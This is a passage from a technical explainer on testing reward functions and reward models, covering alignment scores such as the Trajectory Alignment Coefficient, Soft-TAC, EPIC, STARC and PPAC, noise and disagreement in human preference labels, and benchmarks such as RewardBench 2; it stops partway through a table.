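Comparing results within each person makes 11 participants more informative than splitting them into separate groups would. But the ranking came from the task's own metric, the number of steps without hunger, rather than from a human expert. The same metric then determined which reward was better, so participants got a summary of error-free preferences, which real experts cannot supply.

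Most of the choices also had a clear right answer. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, while those trained on the other averaged fewer than two. The study is good evidence that the score helps people recognise a broken reward, but much weaker evidence that it helps them choose between two rewards that both work.

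A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked participants to set the weights themselves. It used Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The reward has eight parts, including distance to the pad, speed, tilt, engine use and crashing. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better one in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs.

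Muslimani and colleagues randomly assigned six practitioners to see the coefficient and five to work without it. Both groups could change the weights as often as they liked and see every clip's return under the current weights. The control group could in principle have counted the misordered pairs by hand, so the study tests the value of the coefficient more than the value of the preferences.

Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test episodes in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. The individual results show how little data lies behind those averages:

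| Group | Landing success for each participant's reward | Coefficient of each reward, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| With the score | 60%, 100%, 0%, 17%, 100%, 99% | 0.75, 0.62, 0.42, 0.73, 0.76, 0.81 |
| Without the score | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 99% | 0.68, 0.61, 0.24, 0.41, 0.64 |

The control group's 20% represents one person. Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042, but from a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. The two-sided value is about 0.08. If one more control participant had succeeded, even the one-sided value would have risen to about 0.13. The effect is in the same direction as in the earlier study, and a large benefit is plausible, but the gap between 20% and 63% is a very rough estimate of its size. Participants with the score also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale.

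The table also shows that a higher coefficient didn't guarantee a better lander. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That reward scored 0.73, but agents trained on it landed only 17% of the time, probably because they rarely came across a safe landing to learn from. Another participant's reward scored 0.62, and agents trained on it landed every time. The score did tend to expose outright mistakes. The lowest score, 0.24, went to a participant in the control group who, perhaps by accident, gave the lander 20 points for crashing.

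### Training a reward on the score

Tuning by hand was slow even with the score. Participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with about 50 times for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore asked whether a computer could find weights that maximise the coefficient.

The usual training methods make small changes to the weights and follow the slope of the score. But the coefficient changes only when a pair switches order, so small changes usually have no effect on it. Soft-TAC replaces this step with a smooth curve. For each pair, let $\Delta G$ be the return of the first outcome minus the return of the second, and let $y$ be 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. Soft-TAC is the average over all pairs of

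$$y \tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G),$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. As $\alpha$ grows, each correct pair approaches 1 and each wrong pair approaches −1, so without ties the average approaches the coefficient itself.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry loss mainly in how it treats pairs that the reward misranks by a wide margin. Under Soft-TAC, these pairs have little effect on training, and nearly tied pairs have the most. Suppose the reward puts the rejected outcome 3 points ahead. With $\alpha = 1$, the slope of the Soft-TAC curve is about 0.01, so the pair hardly affects training. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.95, close to its maximum.

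Soft-TAC largely ignores a comparison that the reward gets badly wrong, which helps when the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $\alpha$, random label errors don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each label is more likely right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct labels. Their experiments used $\alpha = 1$, so the proof does not strictly cover them. Ignoring such comparisons could also do harm, for example if the only crash in the data is correctly labelled and the reward gets it badly wrong.

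In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues used Soft-TAC to learn rewards for different driving styles. For fast driving, they generated 1,429 preferences by comparing lap times and learned only the weight on progress along the track. The Bradley–Terry loss lowered this weight from its default of 1 to about 0.5, while Soft-TAC raised it to between 4 and 8. Over six training runs for each learned reward, agents trained on the Soft-TAC rewards were clearly faster, averaging 270.7 seconds a lap, against 277.7 for Bradley–Terry and 276.0 for the default.

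The learned rewards had nearly identical coefficients, though, at 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for Bradley–Terry. Soft-TAC ordered the pairs only slightly better, but it gave progress more weight relative to the other terms in the reward, which changed the policy's behavior.

Experts watched and ranked races for aggressive and timid driving, which produced 118 pairs. Muslimani and colleagues learned the weights on overtaking and collisions and kept the others fixed. Agents trained with the aggressive Soft-TAC reward averaged 24 collisions per race, compared with 19 for Bradley–Terry and 9 for the default. With the timid reward, they averaged 1, compared with 2.5 for Bradley–Terry and 4.4 for the default. Not all of the differences from Bradley–Terry were significant.

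The timid rewards had coefficients of about −0.27, so they put most of the experts' pairs in the wrong order, yet they produced the most timid drivers in the comparison. One likely reason is that the fixed terms, such as the reward for progress, favoured faster races whatever the two learned weights were. Muslimani and colleagues also picked the most timid checkpoints from each training run before the final evaluation. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute numbers reflect the selection as well as the reward.

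The results in Lunar Lander were weaker. Soft-TAC rewards led to successful landings 70% of the time and Bradley–Terry rewards 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. The simulator's default reward led to successful landings every time, yet it scored only 0.62 on the expert's preferences, while the Soft-TAC rewards scored between 0.81 and 0.88.

Those higher scores were measured on the same pairs that Soft-TAC was trained on, so they are not an independent test. They may only mean that eight weights were enough to reproduce most of the 148 answers. Keeping some pairs out of training, say 40, would have allowed a real test.

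Some of the pairs also had little to do with landing. For instance, when both clips showed a crash, the expert preferred the quicker one because it saved fuel. An agent can still learn to land from a reward that ranks many such pairs incorrectly.

### Distances between two reward functions

An older line of work measures how far a reward function is from a reference reward known to be right, without using human rankings. This is again difficult because equivalent rewards can contain different numbers. For instance, doubling a reward may move it far from the original without changing the behavior it encourages.

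Gleave and colleagues solve this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes the effect of shaping. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of $m$ over all states. EPIC replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$ with

$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(m(s') - \bar{m}\bigr).$$

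If shaping raises the reward for reaching $s'$, it lowers the rewards for leaving $s'$ by a matching amount, so $m(s')$ falls and cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

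Unlike the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, EPIC guarantees a limit on how much the best policy for one reward can lose under the other. This limit is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a factor $K$, which is larger when the chosen transitions cover the policies' behavior poorly. For transitions drawn evenly, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. The small food-and-water grid has 64 states and 6 actions, so $K$ can reach 24,576 and the guarantee can be very loose.

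EPIC's random draws also include impossible transitions, such as a car jumping from one street to another. A learned reward isn't trained on these transitions, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the reward's values for them are unreliable. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses only transitions that the environment can produce, so the tester has to know how the environment works. Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions in EPIC deliberately, because those transitions might become possible where the agent is finally used. Which choice is better depends on how much the environment is likely to change.

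*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that ignores one more harmless difference between rewards. Suppose one reward gives 10 points when pulling a lever succeeds, which happens half the time, and another gives 5 points for every pull. Both give an average of 5 points per pull, so they rank all policies the same way. STARC adjusts for this difference and for shaping, puts both rewards on the same scale, and then measures the distance between them.

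Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the worst possible loss and that a large one means a serious loss is possible. Under their definition of loss, EPIC guarantees neither. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance can provide the second guarantee for every environment at once, because even a terrible reward does no harm in an environment where actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance within one environment.

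Skalse and colleagues also object to testing a learned reward on a fixed set of examples, because training moves the policy into situations outside the set. The objection applies to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient too.

But a designer who already had the right reward would usually just train on it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a reference reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data, or looking for clusters of similar rewards among models trained in different ways, on the theory that methods that agree are more likely to be right, though those methods could all share the same mistake. Distances are more clearly useful for checking whether a modified reward still matches an original that the designer trusts.

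### Ranking whole policies

Wang and colleagues accept that a reference reward is usually unavailable, but argue that scores based on pairs are too coarse. Every reward that orders all the pairs correctly scores 1, even if some of these rewards are better than others. Their alternative, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), uses the pairs to build a longer ranking.

It treats the preferred trajectories as the work of an expert and the rejected ones as the work of a single weaker policy. First, it trains a copy of the weaker policy by imitation. It then uses the preferred trajectories to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert from then on. Finally, it moves the copy towards the expert in small steps:

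$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V_k(s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $k$ takes action $a$, $V_k(s)$ is the average of $Q$ over that policy's actions, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Actions that are better than average become more likely. If the estimates of $Q$ are exact, each policy is better than the one before.

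To test a reward, PPAC runs every policy from the same starting states, computes each policy's average return and ranks the policies by it. The score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which PPAC built the policies.

Wang and colleagues tried this on a grid game where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They made five rewards for each task: the true one, a shaped version, one with a small bonus for an irrelevant goal, one with a large bonus for it, and a constant or random one.

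| Reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks | PPAC, key and door | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC distinguishes between rewards that the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient cannot. It also did better than STARC, which had access to the true reward but still gave a large distance between that reward and its shaped version. The large distance contradicts STARC's theory, so it probably came from how the experiment approximated the distance.

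The comparison puts the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient at a disadvantage, however. Every pair matched a fully trained agent with the same half-trained one, so the test in effect repeated one comparison many times. Even the random reward scored exactly −1 on HalfCheetah, whereas 50 unrelated pairs would have given a score nearer 0. The 12 trajectories in the 2025 user study came from agents at several skill levels and make 66 different pairs. A set like that might have exposed the irrelevant bonuses too. PPAC's advantage may therefore come from the extra policies it creates, and a tester could also compute Kendall's tau on those.

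Creating them requires strong assumptions. PPAC assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy, but people often prefer the better of two bad outcomes, as the Lunar Lander expert did with the crashes. Wang and colleagues also warn that with few trajectories the estimates of $Q$ become unreliable, so the policies may not improve from one step to the next. In that case the reference ranking is wrong, and a good reward would score lower for disagreeing with it.

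## Where the human ranking comes from and how far it can be trusted

A ranked-pair test treats the human ranking as the right answer, but people often rank the same pair differently when asked again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored details about the person and the other did not. The participants were the best judges of their own preferences, but when ten of them repeated 75 of these judgments three days later, they chose the same answer only 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

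This inconsistency limits how well any reward can score. Suppose each judgment matches the person's settled preference with probability $a$, and mistakes in the two sessions are independent. The sessions agree when both judgments are right or both are wrong:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.68, \quad\text{so}\quad a = 0.8.$$

A reward that perfectly captured these people's settled preferences would therefore match only about 80% of their labels. With 75 repeats, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 88%. The estimate also counts a person who changed from a preference to a tie as inconsistent.

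### Who supplies the ranking

The simplest way to get a human ranking is to ask one expert, like the researcher who ranked the Lunar Lander clips. A single expert applies a consistent standard, but nobody can tell which rankings reflect the task and which reflect personal taste. A small panel makes the difference visible. For *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), four annotators with long experience of data visualisation compared outputs. The researchers combined their rankings into a consensus and measured how well the four agreed, because a consensus means little if the annotators disagree.

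Larger groups average out individual mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly splits its human judgments into random halves and estimates people's preferences from each half. The reliability is 0.975 when the adverts carry a label and 0.966 when they don't. The group's preference is therefore reproducible, but this test wouldn't reveal a bias that all raters share, because it would appear in both halves. Single judgments can be far noisier than the average, and many pair tests have only one judgment per pair.

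Comparing two outputs is faster than scoring one against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Annotators for *JudgmentBench* (2026) took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes to score an output. But when comparing, they preferred the output of higher intended quality only 67% of the time. Better tools can make annotators' labels more useful. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from annotators who could use search engines and leading language models improved a reward model by 3.2 points. Labels made with guidelines and notes on each pair, but without those tools, improved it by 1.1 points.

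Language models cost much less than people to use as judges, and sometimes they are a fair substitute. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs that a language model had also judged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.63 and 0.66.

Raw agreement can be misleading without a correction for chance. Four language models that labelled legal answers for *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the sources supported an answer. But they called 86% of the answers fully supported. Two judges who assigned that label at random at the same rate would both choose it for 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement is at most (84.3 − 74)/(100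 − 74), or about 0.4.

Machine labels are most dangerous when their errors are all in the same direction. In the study of personal memories, a language model that could see the user's stored details matched the user's choice on 59.6% of the clear preferences, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Both did little better than always picking the more popular type of answer, and both chose the personalised answer much more often than users did. Users' inconsistency explains little of this disagreement. Even if 15% of the clear labels are wrong, as the 74% repeat rate implies, the language model matches settled preferences only about 64% of the time.

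*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives more direct evidence that disagreement among people can hardly explain why language-model judges departed from human ratings. Nine people rated 300 answers, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. How well a reward model predicts human votes also depends on the model and the subject. In *DualEval* (2026), which compares two reward models with decisive human votes, the public model predicted 57% of votes on coding and 71% on mathematics, while the proprietary one predicted 74% and 88%.

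A program that checks correctness avoids most of these problems, because its results are consistent and don't depend on style. Sun and colleagues labelled robot trajectories this way, ranking every success above every failure. But a program checks only what its author specified, so it can't, for example, rank two correct answers by clarity if it only checks correctness.

### Why fragments of behaviour mislead

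Raters in control tasks often see short clips rather than whole trajectories, because clips are quicker to judge. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this the partial-return model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. It is the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's total reward, $G(\sigma)$, as its score.

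Their counterexample is a grid where each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the model predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

They propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a fragment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

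$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \bigl(G(\sigma) + V^*(s_T)\bigr).$$

Regret is the return that the agent has lost. Suppose both clips start four steps from the goal, so $V^*(s_0) = -4$. The first clip moves two steps towards the goal, leaving two to go, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second moves two steps away, leaving six to go, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same two values. The regret model instead scores each clip by minus its regret, and predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

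To test the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a person made. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well, and the evidence comes from one small game whose rewards the participants had learned.

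A correct reward can fail a pair test if the rater was thinking about what would happen after the clip. For example, the reward ranks a car speeding towards a wall above one that has just escaped with a scrape, because only the scraped car has lost a point so far. A rater who expects a crash may prefer the scraped car. A wrong reward can also pass. In the grid, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step leaves the difference between any two clips of equal length unchanged. A test made of such clips would pass the new reward, even though that reward encourages the agent to avoid the goal forever.

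Comparing complete outcomes that start from the same state largely removes the problem. Both trajectories have the same $V^*(s_0)$, and no reward remains after the end, so $V^*(s_T) = 0$. Regret is therefore a constant minus the return, and the two models rank every pair the same way. In the grid, walking straight to the goal returns −4. Taking two steps away first takes eight steps in total and returns −8. The direct route is better by 4 on either measure.

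The proof requires predictable results. Suppose an agent can either take 0 points for certain or gamble, with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10. Gambling is the better decision because it is worth 0.5 points on average. If the agent gambles and loses, a rater who judges decisions will still prefer that trajectory to the safe one, but a rater who judges results will prefer the safe one. Raters can disagree this way even when they see the whole trajectory, so the tester has to tell them whether to judge the decision or the result.

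The distinction matters less for most language-model data, because a complete answer to a single prompt is a complete outcome. But one reply in the middle of a conversation is only a fragment. A clarifying question, for example, may look unhelpful on its own but lead to a much better answer.

### Teaching people to rank as the model assumes

A designer can also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tests three ways in the delivery game: displaying each clip's return or regret, training people to calculate one of them, and rewording the question.

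Displaying the numbers worked for both models, with about 40 people in each group. Training also worked, with ten people per group. When participants moved to a new game, those trained on partial return still ranked by it, but those trained on regret ranked by regret no more than untrained people did, perhaps because the calculation had tired them.

Rewording the question had small effects in this experiment, which had only nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where each path led. The only significant shift was towards judging decisions, which they had not intended.

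Closer conformity to a preference model did not always produce a better reward. The group trained on partial return followed that model closely, but rewards learned from its answers did worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness in the grid example, which is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the reward per step.

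A tester can reasonably tell raters to judge the final result, since that is what the return should measure. But if the tester shows them the returns from the reward under test, they may copy its ranking, and the reward would then pass even if it is faulty.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random. A perfect reward disagrees with exactly those labels and scores 90%. More generally, if a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and the reward orders a share $a$ of the pairs correctly, its expected score is

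$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a.$$

With $e = 0.1$, a perfect reward scores 90% and a reward that is right on 95% of pairs scores 86%, so the noise shrinks the gap between them from 5 points to 4. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient shrinks by the same factor, so a perfect reward gets 0.8 instead of 1.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. If a reward scores 88% on 200 pairs, the formula gives a true accuracy of 97.5%, but the margin of error runs from about 92% to 100%, so the reward could be perfect or wrong on one pair in 13. Testing two rewards on the same pairs helps, because only the pairs they order differently matter. But if a perfect reward and a slightly worse one differ on a single pair, there is a 10% chance that the label will agree with the worse one. A score well above 90% would suggest that the reward has learned the raters' mistakes.

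Having several people label each pair reduces random errors. If three people label each pair and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Extra labels don't reduce errors that raters share. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong because raters chose a longer answer over a better one. A reward with the same bias toward length can score 100% while the perfect reward scores 90%, so the test ranks the worse reward higher.

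Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found signs of such a shared lean in a dataset where people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that doesn't prove the new verdicts are better. A person who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the gap may come from raters who were just severe. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

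### Disagreement that is not error

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large collections of answer pairs with several labels each. The four raters who judged each pair in MultiPref disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs where no rater had a strong preference. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five raters per pair, the figure was 24%. Kappa, weighted to count larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

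Zhang and colleagues then examined samples of these disagreements by hand. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Many of the other disagreements came from vague prompts or from how much the answer assumed the reader knew. For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and an answer that mentions the Copenhagen interpretation may confuse readers who don't know the term.

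More labels make this kind of disagreement clearer but can't remove it. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, a reward that gives each answer one score can match at most 60% of individual choices.

Whether a minority rater is wrong depends on the role the raters play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, raters apply the designer's own standard on the designer's behalf, so a rater who departs from it has made a mistake. In the evidence role, raters' answers are evidence about some fact, and a dissenting answer is weaker evidence. In the authority role, raters have the right to decide what the system should do, so a dissenting answer is a vote, and discarding it denies that rater a say in the decision.

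Some answers reflect no preference. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases where someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that 25 concerned content on which nobody would have a stable view. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common such answers are overall.

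*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that differ from person to person. Its 2,830 questions come from an existing dataset, and each has a list of points that the user wanted covered. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer that addressed the points, which counts as the preferred answer, and one that deliberately avoided them. Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated answers that drew complaints.

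The preferred answers averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for meeting the user's points, and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two differ only in personal fit, but their scores also show a smaller gap in general quality. On questions about society and culture, the preferred answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. The annotators scored the answers against the list of points, and nobody asked the original users which answer they liked.

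The best reward model reached 75.9% in its strongest subject area. Given the user's list, Gemini-3-Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so most pairs have a clear answer for a judge who knows what the user wants. But in the main test the reward models received no information about the user. They could be right only where the user's wishes overlapped with general taste, or where style indicated the preferred answer. After training on similar pairs, a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred answer up to 65% of the time. Rewording the answers barely changed the reward models' accuracy, which suggests they relied on more than style.

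The 76% therefore partly reflects missing information. Adding the user's raw history made the reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first turn that history into a list of likely wishes recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. Ma and colleagues also compare the benchmark with the quality of trained policies, but the link between the two does not depend on whether the benchmark's labels are right.

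### Ties and cycles

People often have no preference between two outcomes. In the memory study, 148 of the 821 usable judgments (18%) were ties. If testers force a choice on such pairs, the labels are random, so even a perfect reward would get about half of them wrong and score only about 91% here. *SoliReward* (2025), on rewards for generated video, criticises forced comparisons for adding this kind of noise.

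Dropping ties removes the noise but also hides a fault, because a reward model may strongly favour one of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a leading reward model on pairs that most raters had called a tie. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. Reward models almost never give two answers exactly the same score, so a test can catch this fault by requiring the score gap on tied pairs to be small. RewardBench 2 has a subset for questions with several equally good answers. Raters also need a separate "can't tell" option, as they had in the delivery game, because being unable to judge is different from judging two outcomes equal.

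Cycles are harder to interpret because a group can produce one even if every member is consistent. If three people rank the outcomes A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B from best to worst, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can match all three majority preferences. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert connects this problem to theorems showing that no method of combining preferences can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness. He adds that one person's preferences drift over time and depend on how the options appear on screen.

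Ordinary mistakes create cycles too. Suppose a person truly ranks A, B, C but gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time. A cycle appears if only the comparison of A and C is wrong, or if the other two comparisons are wrong and that one is right. The chance is 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.1² × 0.9 = 9%. A tester who finds cycles in 9% of triples therefore has no evidence of cyclical preferences, but can use that figure to estimate the error rate. Answers chosen at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

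### Whether to use only undisputed pairs

Many researchers avoid these problems by keeping only clear cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models on the 291 pairs where users had a strong preference, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. The ranking of the crash pair for driving rewards is also undisputed, so differences in taste can't explain a failure on it.

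But clear pairs tend to be easy, and a reward with badly wrong weights can still pass them, as two of the driving rewards did. Filtering also changes what the test covers. Safety played a part in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, and another 20% involved two different ways of refusing a request. A test without such pairs could not show how a reward treats some of the decisions that developers most need to get right.

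It is reasonable to leave disputed pairs out of a pass/fail test, since a miss on one doesn't refute a reward, but they are worth keeping to test the size of the score gap. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the Bradley–Terry formula implies a gap of about 0.4. A reward with a gap of 3 in favor of that answer implies that 95% will prefer it, which is far too high for these raters even though the order is right.

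Such a test needs many more raters. With four per pair, as in MultiPref, the margin of error on a 60% share is nearly 50 points either way, and with 100 it is still about 10. A designer can afford that many raters for only a few disputed pairs, and should choose the pairs where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

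## Benchmarks of answer pairs for language reward models

Good rankings are expensive to collect, so developers of reward models share them. A public benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers that someone has already ranked. Anyone can run a reward model on it and compare the model's score with those of other models.

### One item from prompt to score

One question in the benchmark RewardBench 2 is what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle, because every angle is below 90° and no two are equal.

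The question, like most prompts in the benchmark, came from a real conversation between a person and a chatbot. *RewardBench 2* describes how the developers sorted these prompts by subject and made sure that none appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models. For each maths question, they collected five answers from each of eight language models and took the most common result as the provisional solution. A small language model marked the answers against it, and the developers kept one correct answer and three incorrect ones. Because the most common result and the marking could both be wrong, the developers also checked every maths item by hand. All three incorrect answers to this question describe the triangle as obtuse, and one includes the claim that 80° is greater than 90°.

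We give the reward model the prompt with each answer in turn, and it scores each one. Suppose it gives the correct answer 2.1 and the others 1.4, 0.3 and −0.8. The correct answer has the highest score, so the item counts as a hit. If one of the wrong answers had scored 2.2, the item would be a miss, however low the other two scored. Accuracy is the share of items that are hits.

### RewardBench and its successors

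The format began with *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released in March 2024. It had 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). Many pairs were easy; for example, a hundred of the chat pairs compared an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. By October 2024 the best reward model scored 94.1%, which left little room to distinguish good models from better ones.

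RM-Bench, also from 2024, made the differences between the answers in each pair subtler. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, of which 529 are maths, 441 safety, 228 code and 129 chat. For the chat prompts, the developers took an answer from GPT-4o and inserted factual errors into a copy, so the two answers are otherwise much alike.

They then wrote each answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives a three-by-three grid of comparisons. Both answers have the same style in three of them. The correct answer is more elaborate in three easy comparisons and less elaborate in three hard ones. A reward model that only preferred elaborate answers would be right on every easy comparison, wrong on every hard one and right on about half of the rest,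 so its average accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

RMB, another benchmark from 2024, widened the range of situations to 49 because people want different things in different settings. It tests helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and some of its items have several rejected answers. The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of two models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a table in which Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scores higher than the paper's own model on RewardBench 2 (76.7 to 65.6) but lower on RMB's pairs (64.9 to 78.0).

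A human vote for an answer may reflect its accuracy, tone or length, and the vote alone doesn't show which. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests preference and correctness separately. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has one set of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other set has 2,555 prompts from existing tests with checkable answers. For each prompt, a language model wrote 32 answers, and a program marked them right or wrong. The wrong answers are mistakes the model made without being asked to.

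The best reward model averaged 69% on pairs from the correctness set. A baseline that preferred the longer answer got only 31% of the coding pairs right, so preferring the shorter answer would have got about 69% right. On those pairs, that rule would have beaten all but one of the 15 reward models and judges in the comparison.

JudgeBench also tests correctness, in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. In the table by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o picks the right answer in 59.8% of JudgeBench's pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

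Reward models seem to need separate tests for preference and correctness. *RewardBench 2* reports that across 17 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench and 0.89 with PPE's human votes. But the developers had deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed preferences, which makes them easy to identify on any benchmark. Without those three, the published scores give correlations of 0.78 and 0.46. Among reward models that someone might use, accuracy on factual and technical items is therefore a much weaker guide to agreement with human votes than the 0.89 correlation implies.

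LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* uses human votes to test both a reward model's accuracy on single votes and its ability to rank language models. A reward model that picks the winner in only 60% of votes can still rank the language models well if its mistakes don't depend on which one wrote the answer, because those mistakes average out over thousands of votes. LMArena suggests that accuracy on single votes may matter more for training, which depends on the score of each answer.

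### RewardBench 2 in detail

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from people. In every domain except Ties, the reward model must pick the one right answer from four, so random guessing would score 25%. The last column shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average when the benchmark's paper appeared.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer the preferred one | Top model |
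|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 84.6% |
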